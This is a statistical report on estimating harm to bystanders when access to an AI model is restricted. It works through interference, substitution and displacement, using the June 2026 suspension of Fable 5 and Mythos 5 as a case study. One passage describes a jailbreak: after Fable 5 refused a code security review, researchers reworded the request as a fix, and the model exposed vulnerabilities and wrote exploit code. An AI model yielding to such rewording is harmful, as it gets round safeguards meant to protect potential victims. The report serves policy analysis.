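# Estimating harm to non-users when access to an AI model is restricted for some users

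## What is being estimated, and why ordinary comparisons miss it

A restriction is a rule that removes or narrows some users' access to an AI model that other people can still use. Developers impose most restrictions, and governments impose a few. Many are meant mainly to protect bystanders, people who can be harmed, or spared harm, by what someone else does with the model. Estimating the harm a restriction spares them is a problem in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with what would have happened under a different course of action. This is difficult because the standard methods in that field assume that what one person receives does not affect anyone else.

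Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is for general use and has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. Mythos is available only to cyberdefenders and life scientists whom the company has vetted. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, lists the dangers as cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. When the first Fable model came out in June 2026, Axios's *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described the model's safeguards as a way to stop everyday coders from using it to hack infrastructure. The people with most at stake therefore include many who may never have used Claude, such as the patients of a hospital whose network an intruder would otherwise shut down.

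Vetting is one of several kinds of restriction. Another is requiring payment, as xAI did in January 2026 when it limited image generation by Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, to paying users. Some restrictions set a minimum age, and Anthropic's consumer terms have long required Claude users to be at least 18. Others depend on place or nationality. The June 2026 US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was short-lived, while Anthropic's September 2025 rule against serving companies majority-owned from unsupported regions such as China has lasted longer. Account bans remove individual users. In August 2025, Anthropic reported banning a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them.

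Access restrictions differ in whom they exclude. A ban excludes people the developer has caught misusing the model, while a paywall excludes anyone unwilling to pay, most of whom would never have harmed anyone. A rule can therefore exclude a million people without reducing the harm to non-users. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a paper that models the expected harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks, treats as decisive the empirical question of whether safeguards reduce access for the kinds of actors who cause most of the harm.

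### Two users and one bystander

Causal inference rests on the idea of a potential outcome, which is the outcome a person would have under a stated course of action, whether or not anyone takes it. Hardt and Recht (2021), in their textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, introduce the idea with a vaccine. Each person has two potential outcomes, one with the vaccine (ill or not ill) and one without, and the effect of the vaccine on that person is the difference between them. Nobody can observe that difference for one person, because each person either gets the vaccine or does not, so we see only one of the two outcomes. Researchers can, however, estimate the average difference over many people.

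The table for model access must be longer because a bystander's outcome can depend on which users have lost access. Take two users, Ben and Carl, and one bystander, Dana. Ben wants to make fake sexual images of Dana. Carl doesn't, but he will make some if Ben asks. Write *a* = (*a*₁, *a*₂) for the pattern of restrictions, where *a*₁ = 1 means that Ben has lost access, *a*₂ = 1 means that Carl has, and 0 means that the user keeps it. Dana's outcome *Y*(*a*) is the number of fake images of her made in a month. The numbers in the table are invented.

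| Pattern (*a*₁, *a*₂) | What happens | Fake images of Dana, *Y*(*a*) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Ben makes the images himself | 4 |
| (1, 0) | Ben asks Carl, who makes fewer | 3 |
| (0, 1) | Ben makes the images himself | 4 |
| (1, 1) | Neither can make any | 0 |

Restricting Ben alone spares Dana one image, restricting Carl alone spares her none, and restricting both spares her four. "The effect of restricting Ben" therefore has no single value, because it is one image if Carl keeps access and four if he does not. Any statement about how a restriction affects Dana has to compare two complete patterns of who is restricted and who is not. Evaluating a real policy requires the same comparison across many bystanders. This report uses "bystander effect" to mean the change in average harm to bystanders when one pattern of restriction replaces another.

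Each row of the table is one pattern of access across users, and only one of these patterns ever occurs. The table has 2ⁿ rows for *n* users, which is four rows for two users and more than a million for twenty. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Challenges in Statistics* that causal inference is typically impossible here without additional structure, because a single experiment reveals outcomes under only one pattern.

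### The assumption that sets the effect to zero

The usual way out is to assume the problem away. Interference is the statistician's word for one unit's treatment changing another unit's outcome, and the no-interference assumption is

*Y*ᵢ(*a*) = *Y*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ).

Person *i*'s outcome may depend on everyone's treatment on the left, but only on *i*'s own on the right. The assumption reduces each person's potential outcomes from 2ⁿ to two, which is why so much applied work relies on it. Cinelli and colleagues trace it to the statistician David Cox in 1958 and note that it suited the field's early problems rather well. Plots of land do not affect one another if they are far enough apart, and one patient's pills rarely affect other patients. Vaccines against infectious disease were the familiar exception.

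No interference is one half of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), which Donald Rubin named in 1980. The other half is that a treatment has no hidden versions, meaning that the same thing has happened to everyone who counts as "treated". Textbooks do not always give the two together (Hardt and Recht use the name only for the no-interference half), but *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) separates them. The second half is also a problem for access restrictions, because being "restricted from Mythos 5.2" can mean different things for different people. A hobbyist falls back on Fable 5.2. A security team may have advanced cyber capabilities on another Claude model, Opus 5.5, through the same verification programme. Someone else leaves Anthropic for a competitor's product. A paywall also has hidden versions, since some people pay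 the fee and keep access while others do not pay and lose it.

Felton, drawing on earlier work by Tyler VanderWeele and Miguel Hernán, notes that even with hidden versions, an estimate can still be interpreted as a weighted average of the versions' effects, with each version weighted by how common it was among the people in the study. The estimate therefore applies only to that mix of versions. If more of the restricted users have a good alternative model next year, the same rule will have a different effect.

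Failure of the first half is more serious. Dana is not a user, so no rule restricts her or leaves her unrestricted. She therefore has no *a*ᵢ, and the right-hand side of the equation is undefined for her. If an analyst assumes no interference anyway, Dana's outcome can depend only on her own treatment. Since she has no treatment, no policy can change her outcome, and *Y*(*a*) must equal *Y*(*a*′) for every pair of patterns *a* and *a*′. The assumption thus sets the bystander effect of every restriction, from a mild age limit to a total shutdown, to exactly zero before anyone has collected any data.

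Analysts usually make this mistake by choosing the wrong comparison. Suppose 20,000 residents of a city use a model, and a new rule removes access for half of them, chosen at random. Fraudsters with access had been using the model to write convincing messages. Without the rule, 40 in every 10,000 residents would lose money to fraud each month, and with it 25 do. A researcher compares fraud rates among the restricted and unrestricted users, as in an ordinary trial. Fraudsters don't choose victims by whether they have an account, so the rate is 25 in 10,000 in both groups. The researcher therefore estimates an effect of zero, although the rule lowered the monthly rate by 15 in 10,000. Even perfect randomisation does not prevent this error, because the rule protects both groups equally.

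Counting the harm that users commit instead of the harm they suffer gives a different wrong answer. In the row of the table where only Ben has lost access, he made no images that month and Carl made three. Comparing restricted with unrestricted users therefore suggests that the rule prevented three images, when it spared Dana one.

Such a comparison measures the loss to users well, such as work they did not finish or money they spent on a substitute. A government weighing a restriction needs this information, but it isn't evidence about how the restriction affects non-users.

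Felton writes about whether social media harms teenagers, a debate that contains a version of the same confusion, and one of his distinctions also applies here. In a typical trial, each participant quits social media while her friends keep using it. If the participants are strangers to one another, no participant's treatment affects any other participant, so the assumption holds within the sample. It still fails in the population, because friends outside the trial continue to affect the participants. A trial that withdrew a chatbot from a thousand users scattered across a country could also satisfy the assumption within its sample. The users would be unlikely to defraud one another, so the estimate of what they lost would be sound, but their possible victims would all be outside the data.

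Statisticians have a framework for cases where treatments and outcomes belong to different units. Zigler and Papadogeorgou (2018), in *Bipartite Causal Inference with Interference*, developed it for air pollution. Their treated units are 473 American power plants, some of which installed equipment that cuts emissions of nitrogen oxides. Their outcomes are hospital admissions for heart and circulatory disease among older people in 23,458 zip code areas. Smoke from one plant drifts over many areas, and each area receives smoke from many plants. The setting is called bipartite because it has two sets of units, with links running from one to the other. Each area's potential outcomes depend on which plants have the equipment.

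Users of an AI model correspond to the power plants, and bystanders to the zip codes. Zigler and Papadogeorgou drop the no-interference half of SUTVA but keep what amounts to the other half, that the same pattern of treatment always produces the same outcome. One weakness of the analogy is that researchers can use physics to predict roughly where smoke will travel, but have no comparable way to predict which stranger a fraudster will write to.

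### What a study has to write down first

An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, chosen before the data or method. Felton recommends defining it by describing a hypothetical trial that would measure it, even if no one could run that trial. For a restriction on an AI model, the description needs five items.

1. Who loses access, and to what. For Mythos 5.2 the answer is everyone outside the verification programmes, and what they lose is the model without Fable's safeguards. The description should also cover who keeps access, because some users protect bystanders. A rule that shuts out a hospital's own security team along with the intruders could raise the harm to patients. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report that proposes differential access to AI for cyber defenders, concedes that without rigorous models of the threat in each domain it is hard to justify or calibrate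 who gets how much.

2. The alternative policy. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* considers public release, release to trusted users and use inside the company only. Set against public release, a trusted-access scheme should reduce expected harm. Set against internal use, the same scheme should increase it. A question about "the effect of vetting" that names no alternative has no determinate sign, let alone a size.

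3. The bystander population. It might be the residents of one country, or the women whose photographs appear on one platform. If an attacker who loses access to the model turns to people outside the chosen population, the study will record harm prevented where harm has only moved.

4. The harm, and the unit in which to count it. Twenty fake images of one woman and one fake image each of twenty women are the same number of images and very different numbers of victims. A restriction can change one count and leave the other alone.

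5. The time window. Restrictions on AI models can be brief. Axios noted that less than three months separated Anthropic's judgment that only a handful of organisations could safely have a Mythos-class model from its release of a public version with safeguards. A study with a one-year window would have mixed two policies together.

For Mythos 5.2, the five items might define the quantity as the change in the number of hospital appointments cancelled because of network intrusions, per 100,000 US residents, over the three months after release, if only vetted organisations have the model instead of every paying customer. Two research teams could work from this definition and know that they were estimating the same thing.

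### The nearest existing evidence

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have estimated how a partial restriction on a deployed AI model affects non-users, though several come close in different ways.

The study closest in design is a hospital experiment in China. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, randomised twice over more than 10,000 outpatient visits. They first divided physicians into two groups, then offered a random half of one group's patients the use of a chatbot before the appointment. Patients of the other physicians never got the offer. The offer lowered the share of patients who left with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from a base of 87%, and raised the share who had diagnostic tests by 2.7 points, from 23%. These are effects on the people with access. Randomising physicians also allowed Chen and colleagues to look for effects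 on bystanders. They compared patients without the chatbot whose physicians were seeing chatbot users with those whose physicians were not, and found no difference.

That null result is good evidence only on whether physicians who see some AI-prepared patients start to treat their other patients differently. Half of the relevant patients were offered the chatbot, and only 17% of those used it, so about one in twelve of those physicians' patients had used it. The experiment would have missed a spillover that appears only at heavier use. It also tested giving people access rather than taking it away, and it measured medical practice, where no one was trying to hurt anyone.

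Other researchers have measured malicious activity directly, but around events that were not partial restrictions. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, tracked weekly reports of malicious internet addresses to the website AbuseIPDB before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They estimate a jump of 1.12 million reports a week (95% confidence interval 625,000 to 1.61 million), about a quarter of the level their model implies just before the release. Because ChatGPT opened to the general public, the study concerns the effect of a model's existence and cannot separate one group's access from another's. A quarter is also a large increase to attribute to a chatbot that had only just appeared. The study has no comparison series, so its estimate would include the effect of anything else that changed around the end of 2022, such as the number of people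 reporting addresses to AbuseIPDB.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines three forums after a US bill against non-consensual sexual images cleared Congress in April 2025 and a large deepfake site shut down within a week. It uses the forums' other pornographic sections to predict what the deepfake sections would have done without these events, and finds that deepfake activity rose. But the law and the site closure left all would-be posters with whatever image models they already had. The paper also counts posts, requests and contributors, not the people depicted.

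In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) measured harm from Grok under an actual restriction. They collected public conversations with the chatbot between 19 February and 27 March 2026, some weeks after the paywall was introduced. Of the roughly 50,000 conversations in which Grok produced an image, about 3% contained a sexualised image of a real person made without consent, and 22.7% of the targets were private individuals. These figures show who the bystanders are and that the harm continued, but the study has no data from before the paywall for comparison.

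*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* does compare the rows, but by calculation. It presents its results as a first-pass calibration, not as forecasts, and the harm that restricted release averts in the model follows from its assumptions about how far safeguards keep dangerous actors out.

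## How one user's access changes harm to someone else

Restricting one user's access to an AI model can affect a non-user in at least six ways. The user might have harmed her, lent his account to someone who would have, or written a tool that many criminals use. He might also have protected her bank's network, sent some of the machine-written letters that kept hers from being read, or taught the developer something by trying to get past its filters.

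Comparing the harm that restricted and unrestricted users suffer misses most of these channels, as in the city fraud example. Developers are more likely to make a different mistake, since they hold the data for it. They can trace harmful acts to the accounts that produced the text, images or code, and then calculate:

harm prevented = (harm traced to unrestricted accounts ÷ number of unrestricted accounts) × number of restricted accounts.

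We call this the account comparison. To isolate the errors that come from interference, we assume that the rule picks accounts at random and that the tracing never fails. The estimate is still wrong in every channel, and it usually makes the restriction look better than it is. The numbers in the worked examples below are invented.

### Direct harm

In the simplest case, a user would have used the model to harm someone, and that person's outcome depends on that one user's access. Suppose fraudsters hold 100 of 10,000 accounts, and each cheats ten people a month with the model's help. A rule restricts half the accounts, including those of 50 fraudsters. These 50 go back to writing their own messages and still cheat four people each a month. The rule therefore reduces the monthly number of victims by 300, from 1,000 to 700.

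The developer's logs show 500 victims traced to unrestricted accounts and none traced to restricted ones, so the account comparison suggests that the restriction prevented fraud against 500 people. That estimate is two-thirds too high because restricted fraudsters cheated 200 people without the model, and the logs don't include those victims. The logs also wouldn't include the victims of a fraudster who moved to a competitor's model.

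A researcher who followed the fraudsters instead of their accounts, perhaps through police records, would find 200 victims in one group and 500 in the other. The difference of 300 is the right answer. This method works only if the fraudsters have separate victims. If two of them would have emptied the same bank account, stopping only one doesn't protect the account's owner.

The most important number here is the drop from ten victims to four, which is how much the model adds to what a criminal can do without it. Anthropic and the US government disagreed about this quantity in June 2026.

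### Borrowed and regained access

A restricted user may get around the restriction by opening a new account under another name or by getting an unrestricted friend to run his requests, as Ben did with Carl. The victim's outcome then depends on both the attacker's own access and that of everyone whose access he could use.

Suppose that 20 of the 50 restricted fraudsters borrow accounts and go back to cheating ten people each, while the other 30 cheat four each. The total is now 500 + 200 + 120 = 820 victims, so the rule has spared 180 people instead of 300. But the 200 victims of borrowed access appear in the logs under unrestricted accounts, which raises the harm traced to those accounts from 500 to 700. The account comparison's estimate of harm prevented therefore rises, to almost four times the true figure. A banned user who opens a new account has the same effect on the figures, because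 the new account counts as unrestricted.

The rule as enforced spares 180 people a month, and a rule that nobody could get round would spare 300. A government needs the first number to decide whether to keep the rule, and both numbers to decide whether to spend money on identity checks.

Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy US national cyber director, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that a blunt restriction can "push workarounds into less transparent channels". If she is right, workarounds become harder to trace when the analyst most needs to trace them. Borrowing also depends on coverage, the share of users who have lost access. Almost everyone knows a possible lender when few people are restricted, but lenders are scarce when nearly all are, and at that point each further restriction prevents more harm than the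 last.

### Shared outputs

Many people can use what one user makes with a model. A programmer who gets a model to write a phishing kit, a package of fake login pages and messages for stealing passwords, can sell it to buyers who have never used the model. Restricting the buyers' access to the model then doesn't protect their victims, whose outcomes depend on the access of everyone who could have made the kit.

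Suppose *k* people would each make and share such a kit if they had access, and that one kit is enough for all the buyers. With *h* for the harm the kit does to bystander *j*, and *a* = 1 again meaning restricted,

*Y*ⱼ(*a*) = *h* × (1 − *a*₁*a*₂…*a*ₖ).

The product equals 1 only if every possible maker is restricted. If even one keeps access, it equals 0 and the full harm occurs. When the rule restricts each person independently with probability *c*, the kit still appears with probability 1 − *c*ᵏ.

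| Possible makers (*k*) | Half of users restricted | 90% restricted | 99% restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65% | 10% |
| 50 | about 100% | 99.5% | 39% |

With ten possible makers, a rule that shuts out nine in ten users at random still leaves a 65% chance that the kit appears. A rule that picks out likely makers can reduce that chance much further, which is one argument for vetting users rather than charging them.

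Comparing restricted with unrestricted accounts fails badly here. Suppose a developer restricts 9,000 of 10,000 accounts, and one of the other 1,000 belongs to a programmer whose kit buyers use to cheat 1,000 people. The unrestricted accounts then average one victim each. Applying that rate to the restricted accounts gives an estimate of 9,000 victims prevented, when the restriction prevented none. Timing also matters. A developer that restricts access after someone has made the kit cannot recall it, so harm in July can depend on who had access in March.

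Shared outputs can also protect people. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* that Mozilla's Firefox team used Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's most capable model, to identify 271 vulnerabilities that it later fixed in Firefox 150. A weaker Claude model had earlier helped the team find 22 security-sensitive bugs. Everyone who installs the update gets the repairs, including people who have never used Claude. This benefit depended on Mozilla having access, and hardly at all on how many other users did. The amount of harm the repairs prevented is harder to estimate, because attackers might never have targeted many of the 271 flaws.

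### Lost protection

As Mozilla's case suggests, restrictions can also cause harm. If a bank's security team loses a model that it uses to find weaknesses, the bank's customers are more exposed to attack, even though they haven't lost access to anything themselves. The same customers are safer if attackers lose access to the model.

Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a month with the model and 60 without it. Defenders stop 70% of attempts with the model and 40% without it. The number of successful attacks is then:

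| | Defenders have the model | Defenders do not |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers have the model | 30 | 60 |
| Attackers do not | 18 | 36 |

Removing only attackers' access to the model reduces successful attacks from 30 to 18, but removing everyone's access raises them to 36, even though attempts fall by 40%. With some other numbers, a total ban would reduce successful attacks, so data are needed to determine which effect it would have.

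The account comparison leaves out this loss. A defender's account shows no harmful acts before or after he loses access, so removing him seems to do no harm. The harm appears in the records of the hospital or bank he was protecting. The estimate again overstates the benefit of the restriction, and it can show a benefit where the restriction did net harm.

### The order of June 2026

The best-documented dispute about lost protection began with a US government order that lasted less than three weeks. In April 2026 Anthropic had shared a Mythos model with a limited group of organisations, warning that its ability to find software flaws made wider release too risky. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that by early June about 200 firms had the model through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme. On 9 June the company released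 a newer model in two versions, Mythos 5 for a small number of Glasswing partners to use in defensive work and Fable 5, the same model with strong safeguards, for the general public. When Fable 5's filters caught a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead.

The US government's directive arrived at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic later explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it disabled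 both models for all customers. Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026) also attributes the worldwide shutdown to the difficulty of enforcing a nationality rule on a shared cloud service.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that the government was restricting access mainly because it feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Amazon researchers had asked Fable 5 to review code for security issues, and it refused. When they asked it to fix the code instead, it pointed out the vulnerabilities, according to Stan's *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts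 defenders* (2026). In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

The directive required a licence for any export of the models and for any transfer to a foreign national within the country. Export-control specialists doubted that the law covered software that people use remotely and never receive. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline to comply* (2026) notes that President Trump had signed an order setting up a voluntary oversight framework for developers just ten days before the directive.

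Anthropic complied but objected. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process based on technical facts. It argued that the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. It reported that in its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight of the other models it tried could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. It also thought that recalling a product over one narrow jailbreak set a standard that would stop every developer from releasing new models, because no one can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks.

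Many outside specialists sided with Anthropic, mainly out of concern for cyber defence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the restrictions, and nearly 150 had signed by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who organised the letter, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risk that other public models did not also pose. Gloster told Bloomberg Government that companies had limited time to strengthen their systems before attackers learned to use frontier AI fully, and that the restriction shortened that time. Josh Kamdjou, who runs an email security firm, saw no need to restrict Mythos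 yet, but thought that later models might do enough harm to change his mind.

Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, doubted that the shutdown was an accident. He told Stokel-Walker that the administration had used export controls as a legal tool when its "real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included". Swire also argued that the United States harms its own security if its allies' banks and power grids lose the best defensive tools.

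The letter's signatories know security work, but many of them build or sell security products, and Stamos is chief product officer at an AI security company. They also published two days into the shutdown, too early for anyone to have counted additional attacks. Their claim fits Mythos 5 better than Fable 5. Only vetted partners had Mythos 5, so suspending it removed almost only defensive use, unless a foreign intelligence service had access through one of them. Fable 5 already blocked many requests to find vulnerabilities and passed them to Opus 4.8, which stayed online throughout, so a security team that had only Fable 5 lost less than the letter suggests.

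If, as Anthropic argued, many other models can do what the jailbroken Fable 5 did, then suspending it took little from attackers and, for that kind of task, equally little from defenders. The government's best reply concerns jailbreaks that nobody had yet found. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually discover a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. A restriction meant to guard against such a rare event could be worthwhile even if it showed no benefit over three weeks.

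#### Access returns in stages

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. According to Bove (2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), the group included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations (Techzine).

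| Group | Access the order allowed | 12–26 June | 26–30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign nationals abroad | Neither model | Neither | Neither | Fable 5 |
| US nationals in the general public | Fable 5 | Neither | Neither | Fable 5 |
| US staff of approved defenders | Fable 5 and, for Glasswing partners, Mythos 5 | Neither | Mythos 5 | Both |

The second column shows the restriction the government ordered, and the third shows the one Anthropic imposed. In the earlier notation, the order set *a*ᵢ to 1 for foreign nationals and 0 for Americans, but in practice it became 1 for every customer. Borrowed access leaves some restricted users partly untreated, whereas here Americans were treated even though the order left them free to use Fable 5.

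An analyst who coded Americans as unrestricted and compared them with foreign nationals would find no difference due to access, and might conclude that withdrawing the models had no effect. A partial ban could have allowed a better comparison, for instance between customers of firms with all-American security teams and customers of firms that rely on foreign staff. The shutdown made that comparison impossible because it left no unrestricted group of customers anywhere. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, by contrast, left other countries with access.

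Comparing the weeks before and after 12 June would not help much either. The public had had Fable 5 for three days, too short a time to establish the normal level of harm when people have access. The defenders' position was also changing for other reasons. Some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, while the EU's cybersecurity agency did not get the access it had been about to receive. Defense One (2026) reported that CISA, the US agency that defends civilian government networks, had gained access to Mythos Preview at around the same time. Even the date of the shutdown is uncertain for some government users. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported on 24 June that parts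 of the National Security Agency had lost Mythos 5, which suggests they had kept it after other users were cut off.

From 26 to 30 June, approved organisations had Mythos 5 and others did not, so this period looks more promising for a comparison. But it lasted only a few days, while a team needs time to confirm and repair a flaw, and an attacker who would have exploited it might not have tried until August. Officials also chose organisations for their role in defending networks, so they differ from the rest in ways that affect how often attackers target them.

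A second restriction began on the same day, when OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to roughly 20 customers whom the Trump administration had approved (ABC News, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026). OpenAI described the model as better at helping people find and fix vulnerabilities than at carrying out attacks. It expected to widen access within weeks and did not want government approval of customers to become the long-term default. Unlike the Anthropic shutdown, this release created an unrestricted group and a restricted one from the start. But OpenAI had not named the 20 customers, so an outside researcher could not tell whose clients had the extra protection. Anyone studying the return of Mythos 5 to defenders would also have to separate its effect from that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached selected customers at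 about the same time.

### Crowding

Ordinary, legal use of a model harms some bystanders. Recruiters, editors and software maintainers can read only a limited number of submissions. When AI users send them more applications, reports or reviews, people who write their own wait longer to be read or are not read at all. No single user does noticeable harm, so the harm to a bystander depends on the access of everyone competing for the same reader.

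Imagine a team that maintains a piece of free software and can check 50 bug reports a week. People who use no AI send 40 reports, and AI users send 160. If the team picks reports at random, it checks a quarter of them, including ten of the 40 handwritten ones. Now restrict a share *c* of the AI users, and suppose that they stop sending reports. The expected number of handwritten reports that the team checks is

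40 × min(1, 50 ÷ (40 + 160(1 − *c*))).

Restricting half the AI users raises the number the team can check from 10 to about 17. Restricting 90% raises it to about 36, and at just under 94% the team can check all 40. Restricting half the users therefore brings less than a quarter of the possible gain. An experiment that restricted a tenth of users would show almost no effect and could badly underestimate the effect of a wider rule.

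The account comparison underestimates the harm prevented here, whereas it overestimates it in most other channels. Sending a bug report is not misuse, so the logs contain no harm to trace and the estimate is zero. Comparing AI users with and without access creates another problem when they compete for something scarce. If an employer has ten interviews to offer, an applicant who gains one takes it from someone else. Comparing applicants with and without the model counts the interviews the first group gains but omits those it took from people who use no AI.

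The evidence for crowding is weaker than the reasoning behind it. A letter on AI-discovered vulnerabilities from the Office of Rep. Latta, a member of the US Congress, says that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found were still unpatched when the company announced its Mythos work on 7 April. The letter warns that checking and repair may not keep pace with discovery. This is good evidence of a bottleneck, although some delay is normal after any discovery, but it doesn't show whether reports from people without AI waited longer as a result. The flaws were also real, so a restriction that reduced the number of such reports could shorten the queue but leave more flaws undiscovered.

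The hospital experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closer to testing the effect on bystanders, because patients share a physician's attention. It found no spillover, but this is weak evidence against crowding because so few patients used the chatbot. In the bug-report example, too, a small change in AI use would have made little difference to anyone else.

### Feedback through the provider

Developers learn from how people use their models, and they apply what they learn to all users. The harm a bystander suffers can therefore depend on the access of users who have no connection to her or to anyone who might attack her.

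The June episode is an example. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. One group of researchers had changed what every Fable 5 user could do, including both attackers and defenders. If those researchers had been unable to use the model, the technique might have kept working until someone with worse intentions found it.

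Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can study and fix jailbreaks. Restricting likely attackers can remove some of the attempts the company would have learned from, but it also removes some of the people most likely to find a dangerous jailbreak. The restriction could therefore increase or reduce harm to non-users.

Such learning can last for weeks, as a randomised experiment on a short-video platform shows. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a campaign against late-night viewing. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform made some users more likely to see videos in which celebrities told them to go to bed. During the campaign week, those users' late-night viewing rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%, and their use stayed higher for several weeks afterwards. The paper's explanation is that the recommendation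 system had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they wanted, learned this from their response to the campaign, and then showed them more.

That experiment measured how much people used the platform, not harm to anyone else. It is evidence that a temporary intervention can change a learning system in ways that outlast the intervention. Anthropic's new classifier shows how such a change can reach other people, because the company applied it to every user. If restricting some accounts leads to a change in everyone's filter, the change affects bystanders in every community at the same time, so comparing communities or accounts cancels it out. The estimate is then too favourable to the restriction if the restriction weakened the filter, and not favourable enough if it strengthened it.

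Comparing Fable 5 before 12 June with Fable 5 after 1 July has a related problem. The model came back with a stricter filter, so the comparison mixes the effect of restoring access with the effect of the filter.

| Channel | Whose access affects the bystander | Expected effect of a restriction on harm to bystanders | Error in the account comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | The user who would target her | Reduces it | Overstates the benefit, because the logs omit harm done without the model |
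| Borrowed or regained access | The attacker and everyone who could lend him access | Reduces it, but by less than a complete loss of access would | Overstates the benefit, because borrowed use appears under unrestricted accounts |
| Shared outputs | Everyone who could make the tool or text | Changes it little until nearly all possible makers lose access; raises it if the output was protective | Overstates the benefit when some makers keep access |
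| Lost protection | The people who defend her | Raises it | Overstates the benefit, because the loss never appears in the logs |
| Crowding | Everyone competing for the same reader | Reduces it, slowly at first and then faster | Understates the benefit, because the logs show no misuse |
| Feedback through the provider | All users of the model | Could raise or reduce it | Could go either way, because the change reaches everyone at once |

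## Harm that moves instead of stopping

A fraudster who loses access to an AI model can switch to another model or tool (substitution) or move the harm to other victims, places or platforms (displacement). One fraudster can do both, but the two distort an estimate of harm in different ways.

Substitution leaves the harm with the same people. If Ben loses access to one image generator and switches to another, fake images of Dana keep appearing. A study that counts images of Dana from every source will correctly find that the restriction did little for her. The developer's logs cover only its own model, so they won't include the new images. Substitution therefore reduces the restriction's true effect, but it biases the estimate only when a study misses harm done with the substitute.

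Displacement is a problem even for a study that counts every victim in a city, whatever tool the offender used, because the new victims may live elsewhere. If they live in the comparison city, the restriction has increased harm in the place meant to show what would have happened without it, so the study overstates the restriction's benefit. If they live outside both cities, the estimate is right for the protected city but leaves out the people who now bear the harm.

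### Two cities

Suppose cities A and B each have 100,000 bystanders. City A restricts half its users, and harm there falls from 10 to 7 cases per 1,000 bystanders. City B restricts nobody, and harm there rises from 10 to 11.5 cases per 1,000. Some fraudsters in A have handed their work to partners in B, who still have access and cheat people there. Nothing else has changed, so this shift accounts for all of B's increase.

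City A has 300 fewer cases and City B has 150 more, so the restriction spared a net 150 people. A researcher who compares the two cities after the change finds a difference of 4.5 per 1,000 and concludes that the restriction spared 450. Adjusting for each city's starting rate gives the same 4.5, because both started at 10 per 1,000 and A fell by 3 while B rose by 1.5.

The next table keeps the fall in A at 300 cases and varies what happens in B.

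| What happens to harm in B | Change in A | Change in B | Net change | What comparing A with B suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of A's fall moves there | −300 | +150 | −150 | −450 |
| Nothing | −300 | 0 | −300 | −300 |
| All of A's fall moves there | −300 | +300 | 0 | −600 |
| B benefits too | −300 | −150 | −450 | −150 |

If all the harm moves from A to B, the restriction doesn't reduce total harm, yet the comparison shows a benefit of twice the fall in A. For online crime, the case in the last row is at least as plausible. Fraudsters in A may have been writing to people in both cities. If so, restricting them also protects people in B, and the comparison understates the benefit.

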